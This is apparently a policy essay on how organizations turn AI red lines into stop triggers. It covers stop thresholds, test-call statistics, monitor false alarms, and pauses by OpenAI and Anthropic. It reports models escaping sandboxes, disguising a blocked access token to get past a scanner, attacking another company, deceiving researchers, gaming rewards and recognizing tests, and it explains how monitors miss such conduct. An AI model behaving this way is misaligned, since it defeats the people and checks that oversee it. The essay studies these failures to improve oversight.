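On average, stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *C* and continuing costs *p* × *H*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a needless stop costs €2,000 in overtime and an unstopped crossing costs €198,000, *H* is 99 times *C* and the employee should stop the agent at any probability above 1%, even if she is 98% sure nothing is wrong. People on duty tend to ask whether a breach is likely, but that would be the right question only if the two mistakes cost the same. OpenAI's new rule of pausing by default after its most severe alerts rightly shifts the decision toward stopping.

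Koessler and colleagues recommend, in general terms, a larger margin of safety for harm that is more serious and harder to reverse, and the formula puts a number on that margin. But it assumes that stopping would avert all of the harm. If a stop would avert only a tenth of it, perhaps because the data have already leaked, the employee should count only that tenth of *H*, and the required probability rises from 1% to about 9%. Because an early stop can avert more of the harm, it is justified on much weaker evidence than a late one.

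For the formula to work, *H*, the harm from crossing a red line, has to be finite. If *H* were infinite, the required probability would fall to zero, and the organization would have to stop at the faintest suspicion, so it could never run anything. A finite value does not make a crossing acceptable, since a red line is meant to hold whatever the benefit. The formula only determines how likely it must be that a crossing is happening before the staff have to stop. An organization that is unwilling to put a number on the harm can choose the probability directly, for example one in 1,000, as long as it does so before an incident.

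A harder problem is that the organization bears most of *C*, while patients, customers or strangers suffer most of *H*. A company that counts only its own losses will wait too long to stop. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues think regulators are better placed than companies to decide what risk is acceptable. Without a regulator, the organization should at least ask someone outside the team that uses the system to estimate *H*.

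### How many clean calls are enough?

The bank stops its voice agent after one confirmed denial that it is an AI. Before launch, the bank also has to decide how many test calls the agent must complete without a denial.

If the agent denies being an AI with probability *r* each time someone asks, the probability of *n* answers in a row without a denial is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3. After *n* answers without a denial, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 such answers.

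The last column of the table assumes, as before, that 50 customers a day ask the agent what it is.

| Clean test calls | Highest denial rate still plausible | Denials per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,825 |
| 300 | 1% | 183 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

An agent can get through 30 test calls without lying and still lie to five customers a day. Even 300 clean calls do little to rule out rare denials, because an agent that lies once in 1,000 answers has a 74% chance of getting through all 300 without a lie.

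At two minutes each, 3,000 calls take 100 hours, so the bank will not repeat them every week. A weekly round of 60 calls can still catch a sudden failure. If an update makes the agent lie in 5% of its answers, 60 calls will reveal it about 95% of the time, but if the agent lies in only 1%, they will miss it more often than not.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 also means a denial to a real customer, and therefore a stop, about every 20 days. If the bank cannot accept that, it should fix the agent rather than loosen the trigger.

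Repeated tests can mislead. An agent that lies in 1% of its answers has only a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 calls. If the bank makes a trivial change after each failure and tries again, the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Whoever signs off on the restart should see the failed rounds as well. The calls must also differ, since having one employee ask the same question 3,000 times mostly tests how the agent answers that question.

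The developer with the replica hospital has a much harder task. To show that novices' success rate is below 1%, it would have to watch about 300 groups try to break in and all fail. Few developers would pay for that, which helps explain why they prefer automated tests that are cheaper but measure the harm less directly.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Test calls produce too few denials to count, but a monitor on a busy system can produce far too many alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, one of which crosses a red line. Its monitoring software catches 99% of crossings and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. Even with these low error rates, the software would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most one true alarm.

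Any given alarm therefore has roughly a 0.1% chance of being real. If *H* is 99 times *C*, the company should stop when that chance reaches 1%, so a single alarm justifies a closer look but not a stop. Reviewing every alarm for three minutes would take 50 hours of staff time a day. The staff would soon start dismissing alarms without reading them, including the real one.

Suppose a second check confirms 99% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. Only ten false alarms a day remain, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to about 9%, above the 1% at which the company should stop.

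| Arrangement | False alarms per day | Crossings caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
| With a second check that makes different mistakes | 10 | 98% | 9% |
| With a second check that repeats half of the monitor's false alarms | 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| Monitor alone, applied only to 1,000 actions outside the agents' approved scope | 1 | 99% | 50% |

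The third row assumes that the second check dismisses only half of the false alarms. This could easily happen if the company uses two similar models that read the same log, because they will probably make the same mistakes. A better second check would use different evidence, such as the database's own records or a phone call to the person who ordered the task.

With one crossing a day, adding the second check also raises the number of missed crossings from about four a year with the monitor alone to about seven. Checking takes time as well, so the software should hold the suspicious action until the result arrives.

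The last row shows how much a written scope can help. If the approved list covers all but 1,000 of the day's actions, and the crossing is among those 1,000, the monitor produces about one false alarm and one true one. The staff can investigate both. But this arrangement misses any harm an agent does within its scope, as when the hospital's new database displayed only each patient's first allergy.

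All these figures assume one crossing a day. If crossings happen only once a year, two checks that together produce ten false alarms a day will produce about 3,650 false alarms for each true one. For very rare crossings, a company needs triggers that almost never have an innocent explanation, such as an agent using a password that nobody issued to it. If the company has no such triggers, and a missed crossing would be catastrophic, the agents should not have the access that makes the crossing possible.

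### When a clean test means little

The arithmetic so far assumes that a test result is a fair sample of what the system can do. It may not be, for two common reasons, and both make the system look safer than it is.

One source of error is weak elicitation, which means testers fail to bring out abilities the model has. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in on 5% of its attempts. A test that allows one attempt per target will record a success rate of 5%, but a criminal who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can correct for this by allowing as many attempts as a real attacker would have, but they cannot try every prompt and tool that someone may invent after release. OpenAI therefore sensibly treats its test results as a lower bound, although this doesn't show how much more the model can do.

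A test can also become too easy. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI learned that the model's ability exceeded what the test could measure, but not by how much. Jackson and colleagues list this problem, called benchmark saturation, among several reasons why such tests show at best whether a model has an ability, not how often its use would lead to harm.

The other reason is that models may recognize tests and behave differently in them. The 2026 incidents suggest that this is a practical concern. Anthropic's Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the false conclusion that real companies' systems were a simulation, so models do form beliefs about whether a situation is real, and those beliefs can be wrong in either direction. Astra, as mentioned, was able to underperform undetected. Neither finding shows how often models change their behaviour because they have recognized a test. Jackson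 and colleagues raise the same concern but give no rate.

The bank can still calculate how much recognition would weaken its evidence. Suppose the voice agent recognizes half of the test calls and never lies in those. Then only 1,500 of the 3,000 clean calls are informative, and the highest plausible rate of denials to real customers doubles to 0.2%. If the agent recognizes 90% of the tests, only 300 calls count and that rate rises to 1%. If it recognizes all of them, the bank has learned nothing about how the agent treats real customers.

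Experts in the Oxford survey agreed that the limits of evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21). Private-sector respondents agreed much less (0.67) than the others (1.45). This may be because they know the tests better, or because they include the people with the most to lose from a stricter threshold, but the survey cannot separate these explanations.

The bank's best remedy is to use real calls. Customers who ask the agent what it is are not testing it, so there is no test for it to recognize. With 50 such questions a day, the bank collects 3,000 answers in 60 days. An employee can listen to all 50 answers the same evening and phone any customer who received a false one. Until it has all 3,000 answers, the bank should treat the launch as a trial, because customers bear the risk of any failures the test calls missed. If the vendor replaces the model in the seventh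 week, the bank must restart the count.

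## Who can order a stop, and have organizations stopped when it was costly?

Suppose that on the last Friday of the month, the bank's voice agent tells a customer that it is human. An employee listens to the recording and confirms that the agent said this, so the operations manager has 15 minutes to take it offline. Then the head of collections phones her and asks her to wait until Monday, because his team is €300,000 short of its monthly target. Under the bank's rules she doesn't need his permission, but he sits on the panel that will decide her promotion.

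The bank chose a sensible threshold and measured the right thing, but the stop still depends on one person being willing to annoy a senior colleague.

### What makes a stop binding

In construction, oil drilling and other dangerous work, many employers give workers stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe without asking a supervisor. The employer promises not to punish a worker who turns out to be wrong. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord and a team leader comes to help. If they cannot fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops.

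A stop trigger has to require someone to act, and stop-work authority only gives people permission. If ten people are allowed to stop the voice agent but nobody is required to, each can wait for the others. The bank can let any employee pause the agent and also name one person on each shift who must pause it when the trigger is met.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts, the company alerts its safety, security and research teams and expects "those teams" to pause the activity. The published rule does not specify which team makes the final decision if they disagree. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour after the monitoring first detected it.

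Whoever gives the order needs protection, because most justified stops will look like mistakes afterwards. At the hospital, where a 1% chance of a crossing is enough to stop the coding agent, as many as 99 of every 100 stops may interrupt a system that was doing nothing wrong. An employer who judges the employee on duty by the outcome will conclude that she panics easily, even though she followed the rule. Reviewers should consider only whether the evidence she had at the time met the condition. The bank could also lower the collections target in proportion to the hours the agent was off, which would give the head of collections less reason to phone.

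A fallback also makes stopping easier, and an organization without one will usually discover during an incident that it cannot afford to stop. The bank can keep enough trained staff to call the customers whose payments are most urgent, and waive late fees for the others until the agent is back. If a similar fallback at the hospital cuts the cost of a needless stop from €2,000 to €1,000, the probability at which the employee should stop the coding agent falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

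### Restrict, suspend or withdraw

Turning everything off is often unnecessary. The idea of a graded response to a misbehaving AI model goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It divides the response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarizes the possible corrections, which range from limiting particular users to shutting down the model, and notes that a developer can combine them. These corrections were meant for developers, but deployers can use them too.

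| Correction | What the bank would do | A problem it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Stop phoning customers whom the bank has recorded as vulnerable | The agent confuses people who are hard of hearing |
| Limit frequency | Make 200 calls a day instead of 10,000 | Staff need to listen to every call while they look for a fault |
| Remove a function | Let the agent remind customers of a payment but not agree a new date | It records the wrong dates |
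| Narrow the use | Phone only customers who have asked for a call | People complain about unexpected calls |
| Shut down | Make no calls | The agent denies being an AI |

Shutting down an agent can mean suspending it until a restart condition is met, or withdrawing it, after which the bank would have to apply for approval as if the agent were new. Amsterdam, for example, withdrew Smart Check. The bank should withdraw the agent after, say, three suspensions for the same fault, because by then the restart condition is evidently too weak.

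A graded scheme is dangerous because there is always something milder to try first. X took a milder step when it put Grok's image editing behind a paywall instead of blocking the sexualized edits. The person in charge should therefore start with the mildest correction that would certainly have prevented the harm, and move to a milder one only after somebody has shown that it works. In the case of the bank's lying agent, none of the first four corrections is certain to have prevented the harm.

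Someone who doesn't own the product should decide whether to restart it. In Amsterdam, the project's own staff wanted more time for Smart Check. An independent reviewer can also make the wrong decision, so reviewers need a written standard, as does the person who orders the stop. Anthropic had automated monitors that flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

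### An internal model that kept trying

The big developers made at least six stops in 2026, some affecting a deployment and others pausing training or testing. Pausing the training of next year's model doesn't make customers safer today. But it can protect outsiders, because models in training now use tools, run code and sometimes reach the internet, so they might attack other people's systems.

The clearest stop of a deployment was an internal one. In spring 2026, OpenAI staff were using a model that could work on one problem for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong. Staff told the model to post the results of a coding contest only to Slack, the office chat service, but it followed the contest's own instructions, which were to post them on GitHub, a public site. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to publish them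 there. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the token.

OpenAI cut off access to the model and rebuilt the safeguards. A new monitor examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, since each step may look acceptable by itself. It can pause a session until the user has looked at it. To decide whether the model could return, staff replayed a few of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were of low severity. The company restored limited access several weeks before it published the account on 20 July.

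Replaying real failures is a good test to run before a restart, and other organizations should copy it. But OpenAI published no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much the test proved. If the set had contained 30 cases and the monitor had caught them all, it could still have been missing about one in ten such failures. OpenAI also defines low severity too broadly. One of the missed actions was an unsuccessful attempt to log in to other employees' machines "without a good reason". The hospital's rules would freeze its coding agent after a single attempt of that kind.

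The account mentions no rule that obliged OpenAI to stop, and does not say how long the pause lasted. The decision seems to have been improvised but good. OpenAI learned that a persistent model will look for a way out of its sandbox, and it strengthened the monitoring for that model's internal use. The main limitation was that it did not apply the same monitoring to all its tests, and in July agents broke out of one of those.

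### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 20 July, when OpenAI determined that its agents were connected to the attack on Hugging Face, it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

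OpenAI then announced a larger measure on 18 August, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI held the largest planned run until 28 August, when the new security requirements were in place, and some small experimental runs were still on hold in September. OpenAI stresses in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

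OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, although it was one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's reason was that customers used Sol with safeguards that had been off during the test. When OpenAI later tested those safeguards, it found that they would have prevented the incident. That is a reasonable basis for leaving a deployment running, but OpenAI was testing its own product after the incident and had a great deal of revenue at stake.

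Whether a written trigger was met in July is disputed. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that several experts think the models may have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause in development. The agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw and broken into another company without human help, which looks much like that level's condition on new kinds of attack. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since in September it called Astra the first model it had placed at Critical.

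OpenAI has given two explanations for the August pause. In September, the company presented it as an application of its general commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". But according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Sam Altman told TIME that the decision was not about a single incident. He said that the company's best models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected. Both explanations may be true, but if nobody can name the event that triggered a pause, nobody can predict whether the same event would trigger another.

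The September pause came about because a model in training used an error in the network settings to reach the live internet on 20 September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and internal use of its most capable models. In June, by contrast, responders had known what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

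If the alert was the most severe kind, the 30-minute rule from August required staff to stop the affected run. No published rule required the wider pause, so OpenAI went further than it had promised. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the attacks had uncovered no way of getting online that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. This test is a much better basis for restarting than a promise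 to be careful, because the attackers were about as capable as the models the environment had to contain. But the conclusion doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and the July agents had put in a lot of effort.

OpenAI also removed the hazard itself by ending live internet access during training for its most advanced models, which now use stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that this would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone. He thought that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI made the change within weeks, so the obstacle was smaller than he feared.

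Stopping has become faster as well. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's November safety post, reports that the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is the more important change, because in September 18 minutes passed before a person started to look, and a faster manual stop would not have shortened that delay.

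### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

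These are the same kinds of conduct that should stop the hospital's coding agent, and OpenAI found them before any customer had the model. The company has not published a passing threshold that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it holds models back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards", and that every model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to customers. Such a review can block a release, but unless the standard is public, outsiders cannot tell a model that narrowly failed from one that the company would have shelved anyway because it was disappointing.

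OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 before release and launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation became public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. The timing shows the pressure on whoever had to decide that the new model was good enough, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried.

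### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also stopped work several times, in one case before any public incident. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. One sign was that it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. In April the company froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and each repaired one had to pass a new certification before Anthropic would use it again.

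Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and its product teams paused most new features. According to Anthropic, each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Of the stops described here, this one comes closest to having a proper restart condition, although Anthropic has not published the criteria.

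The later pauses followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into real organizations during tests. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to a statement in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the work resumed once new software could block an attempted escape before the action ran, end the task and alert a person. On 31 August, some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better version of the software.

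Anthropic does not mention a written rule that required any of this. It also told the public late. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI had paused days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some of its work. The two statements may refer to different things, but anyone who compared the companies in mid-August would have been wrong about which of them had paused.

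| Stop | What stopped | Was a written trigger met? | How long | What allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Internal deployment | None published | Not published | Replay of earlier failures |
| OpenAI, July and August | Training, some research use | Disputed; OpenAI cites a general promise | Two weeks for most; largest run held until 28 August | New security requirements, workload by workload |
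| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Probably for the affected run, not for the rest | 11 days | Attacks by its own agents, repairs, no internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned release | None published | Permanent; successor after seven weeks | Does not apply |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | None published | About a month | New certification of each repaired environment |
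| Anthropic, after the test incidents | Cybersecurity tests, riskier training | None published | Briefly for internal tests, several weeks for training | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation |

The companies did stop, at some cost. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But the stops with a known length lasted between 11 days and a little over a month, and the companies kept selling their existing models throughout. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if safety required it to withdraw its main product, or to wait half a year while a rival moved ahead.

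The developers that paused their own research acted faster than the companies that stopped a live service. Microsoft took 50 days to do so after a newspaper article, and Character.AI took 13 months after a lawsuit. One reason is probably that a developer can pause its own research without breaking a promise to any customer.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies were stopping more often in practice, but they were also weakening their written commitments to stop. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

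Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of Anthropic's justification, which is that if a single developer pauses to put safety measures in place while its rivals carry on without them, the most careful company falls behind and the least careful ones set the pace. O'Brien and colleagues had already listed coordination problems and harm to the company itself among the disincentives to correcting a deployment.

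The argument is strongest for long pauses and close races, and much weaker for pauses like those of 2026. A two-week pause would use up less than a sixth of a three-month lead, and Anthropic's pauses went ahead without any agreement from OpenAI. The condition is also hard to check, because a company knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at everyone else's, and it will be tempted to guess that its competitors are close behind.

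The clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival does without them is similar. When several companies have such clauses, a shared threshold holds only as long as the least careful company respects it. Suppose four developers have the same threshold, and three of them have promised to respect it unless a competitor does not. If the fourth ignores it, none of the other three has to stop, even though all three think the threshold is in the right place.

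Writing the exception down still has some merit. A company does more damage if it promises to stop unconditionally and then quietly carries on, because customers and governments will have relied on the promise. The exception would be more trustworthy if the company had to name the rival, publish its evidence, and get the consent of somebody who doesn't report to the chief executive.

A deployer doesn't need such a clause. If one hospital runs a billing assistant carelessly, a second hospital doesn't make anyone safer by doing the same.

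Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would prefer a common rule. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the industry, which needs coordination with governments and a way to verify it. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November starts from the same worry that a company that holds back alone falls behind. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that an agreement would still have to specify who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

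### What outsiders can do

Nobody outside these companies seems to have ordered any of the six stops. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. Inside OpenAI, the body furthest from the product teams is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident. The committee's role in routine decisions is less certain, because OpenAI says its own judgements about whether the protections are sufficient "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. For a binding restart condition, the company would have to make both the review and the oversight mandatory.

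Independent evaluators can find weaknesses that a company misses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

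The evaluators should have checked the repairs before the restart, and they would have done so if the restart had required their signature. This would have delayed OpenAI by some days and given everyone else a reason to believe that the monitoring worked.

Outside evaluation is especially valuable because the companies' own tests have failed. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not detect misalignment as severe as its models showed in the incidents. It has since added a test that gives the model a misconfigured hacking task it cannot solve within the rules. Outside evaluators may well think of the next such test sooner than the people who designed the earlier ones.

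In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators who would work inside the company, and Altman promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Because they would be there every day, the evaluators could confirm when a pause began, what it covered and whether the restart test was fair, which are facts missing from most rows of the table above. But if they can only observe, they will have no more power than the bank's employee who confirms a denial and then watches the agent continue. The companies could give them a narrow power, such as delaying a restart for seven days while the board considers their objection.

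The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Auditors can check whether a company stopped when its rule required it to, but for most of the stops of 2026 they would have found no published rule to compare the decision with.

Legislators have mostly focused on things other than a duty to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That would make graded responses technically possible everywhere, and it would have helped in July, when OpenAI needed days to find every running copy of the models involved. But having this ability would not oblige companies to use it. Mondaq's *New York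 Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have compelled any of the stops in this record.

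## What is gained and what is lost in the translation?

A stop trigger is easier to act on than the red line behind it, but it usually provides less protection. Organizations can avoid some of that loss if they know where it comes from.

### What organizations gain

The most obvious gain is that people can test a trigger. A banker and a consumer advocate may never agree on what counts as deception, but they can listen to the same recording and agree that the voice agent called itself human. This provides the clarity that the World Economic Forum's council wants from a red line. Testing the trigger also lets the bank find out when its own rule is failing.

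The translation also makes a specific person responsible for acting. The bank's trigger names the operations manager as the person who must act when the bank's agent lies to a customer, a detail no treaty will include. A reviewer will therefore know whom to ask afterwards.

Organizations can also act before diplomats do. The hospital can adopt its rule about false messages this week, without waiting for the framework that Guterres wants.

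The hospital can also fit the rule to its own risks. It knows that a half-finished transfer can lock records its emergency department needs, so after a minor alarm it lets the coding agent finish a batch. Few international negotiators would think of that, and a general duty to stop at once would make this hospital less safe.

Finally, negotiators can learn from what organizations have tried. OpenAI claims that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. If outsiders confirmed this, a treaty could require every developer to do so within a minute, and developers could not easily call that impossible. Failed triggers, false alarms and restart conditions would be just as instructive, but only if organizations publish them.

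### When safeguards can lift a ban

Many of the triggers that developers derive from red lines apply only until someone adds safeguards. OpenAI, for example, began a restricted release of GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it Critical in cybersecurity. Anyone who signed the Global Call hoping to ban systems that can disrupt critical infrastructure could fairly complain that the ban has disappeared.

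OpenAI could answer that safeguards keep criminals out while defenders keep a useful tool. This argument is good when the safeguards are nearly complete, which is hard to achieve. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a criminal with 20 attempts would get through at least once 83% of the time. OpenAI also monitors its users and may stop a criminal before the 20th attempt, but the refusal rate alone would not justify lifting a ban.

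An organization can limit this loss by writing down beforehand after which triggers a deployment may resume with a new safeguard. This should depend on what would happen if the safeguard failed. The bank can let its voice agent return with a new safeguard, because a failure would mean another false statement that an employee can correct by phone. If the first misuse of a capability could kill thousands of people, the developer should leave the ban in place, because nobody could correct the failure.

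### Different lines for the same danger

Even careful organizations can turn the same red line into very different triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates AI self-improvement as Critical if a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set its highest research threshold at roughly a doubling of speed, where a model could compress two average years of progress into one. It measured progress in effective training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

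The two companies measure different things from different starting points, so the comparison is rough. But if AI made research three times as fast, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

Such differences do little harm when the danger is local. A hospital and a museum can choose different thresholds for the same chat assistant, because a wrong answer about a bill matters more than a wrong answer about opening hours. But if several companies can each build a model that helps people make a pathogen, the public's safety depends mostly on the company with the loosest threshold. Local fit is therefore a much better reason to let deployers set their own thresholds than to let developers do so.

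Developers can at least point out that differences between companies' thresholds are informative. If one company has operated under a strict threshold for a year, its competitors can no longer claim that doing so is impossible.

### The measurement drifts away from the danger

A precise trigger measures a proxy for the danger, and the proxy can fail to track it. AI researchers raised this objection in interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine academics. They asked about AI that automates AI research, and the "intelligence explosion" that could follow if each generation of AI built a better one faster than the last.

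Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were divided over whether red lines would help. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should lead to a big response from developers or governments. A stop trigger is similar, so the objections to red lines apply to it as well.

A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit explained the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that people are worried about. Suppose a developer turns "no self-improvement without approval" into a rule to stop if its model solves 80% of a set of engineering tasks. The rule would stop a model that solves 85% but can't tell which experiments are worth running, a skill that many of the interviewees considered the harder part of research. It would miss a model that solves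 only 60% but is so good at the few tasks delaying the company's researchers that their work speeds up enormously.

A stop trigger can be precise without evidence that it detects danger. In the working paper *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, Lee (2026) collected about 397,000 answers from seven models that had to choose between competing values, kinds of evidence or sources of information, and then defined 27 warning signals. A model sets off one of them if it prefers security to the competing value in at least 95% of cases, and GPT-5 nano did so in 96.6%. Anyone can repeat that measurement, but Lee acknowledges that the link between these preferences and what models write when they answer freely still needs validation. A company that used the signal as a stop trigger would therefore not know whether the preference it measured is dangerous.

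The bank's trigger also drifts, although less. It misses customers who never ask the agent what it is. If 2% of the 9,950 who don't ask each day also miss the opening disclosure, 199 people a day think they have talked to a human. The bank could phone a sample of customers afterwards and ask whom they thought they were talking to. These calls would be too slow and expensive to use as the trigger, but making them twice a year would show the bank how much deception the trigger misses.

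Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, and one of them wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could decide as the technology develops. Reporting can reveal a danger that nobody had specified, which a threshold cannot. However, someone still has to act on the report. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had such information and let the test continue. A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and on that occasion a red line would have done better than the responders did.

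The study cannot show how common these opinions are, because the sample was not random and most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. But the forecaster's argument doesn't depend on how many people agree with it. It is strongest for abstract dangers such as self-improvement and much weaker for a false statement or a stolen password, where what is measured is nearly the same as what is prohibited.

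### The author can move the line

An organization that writes its own trigger can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, or word it so vaguely that it never needs to rewrite it.

To find out what developers have committed to, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can check the scoring.

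Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
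| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: tolerated risk and thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

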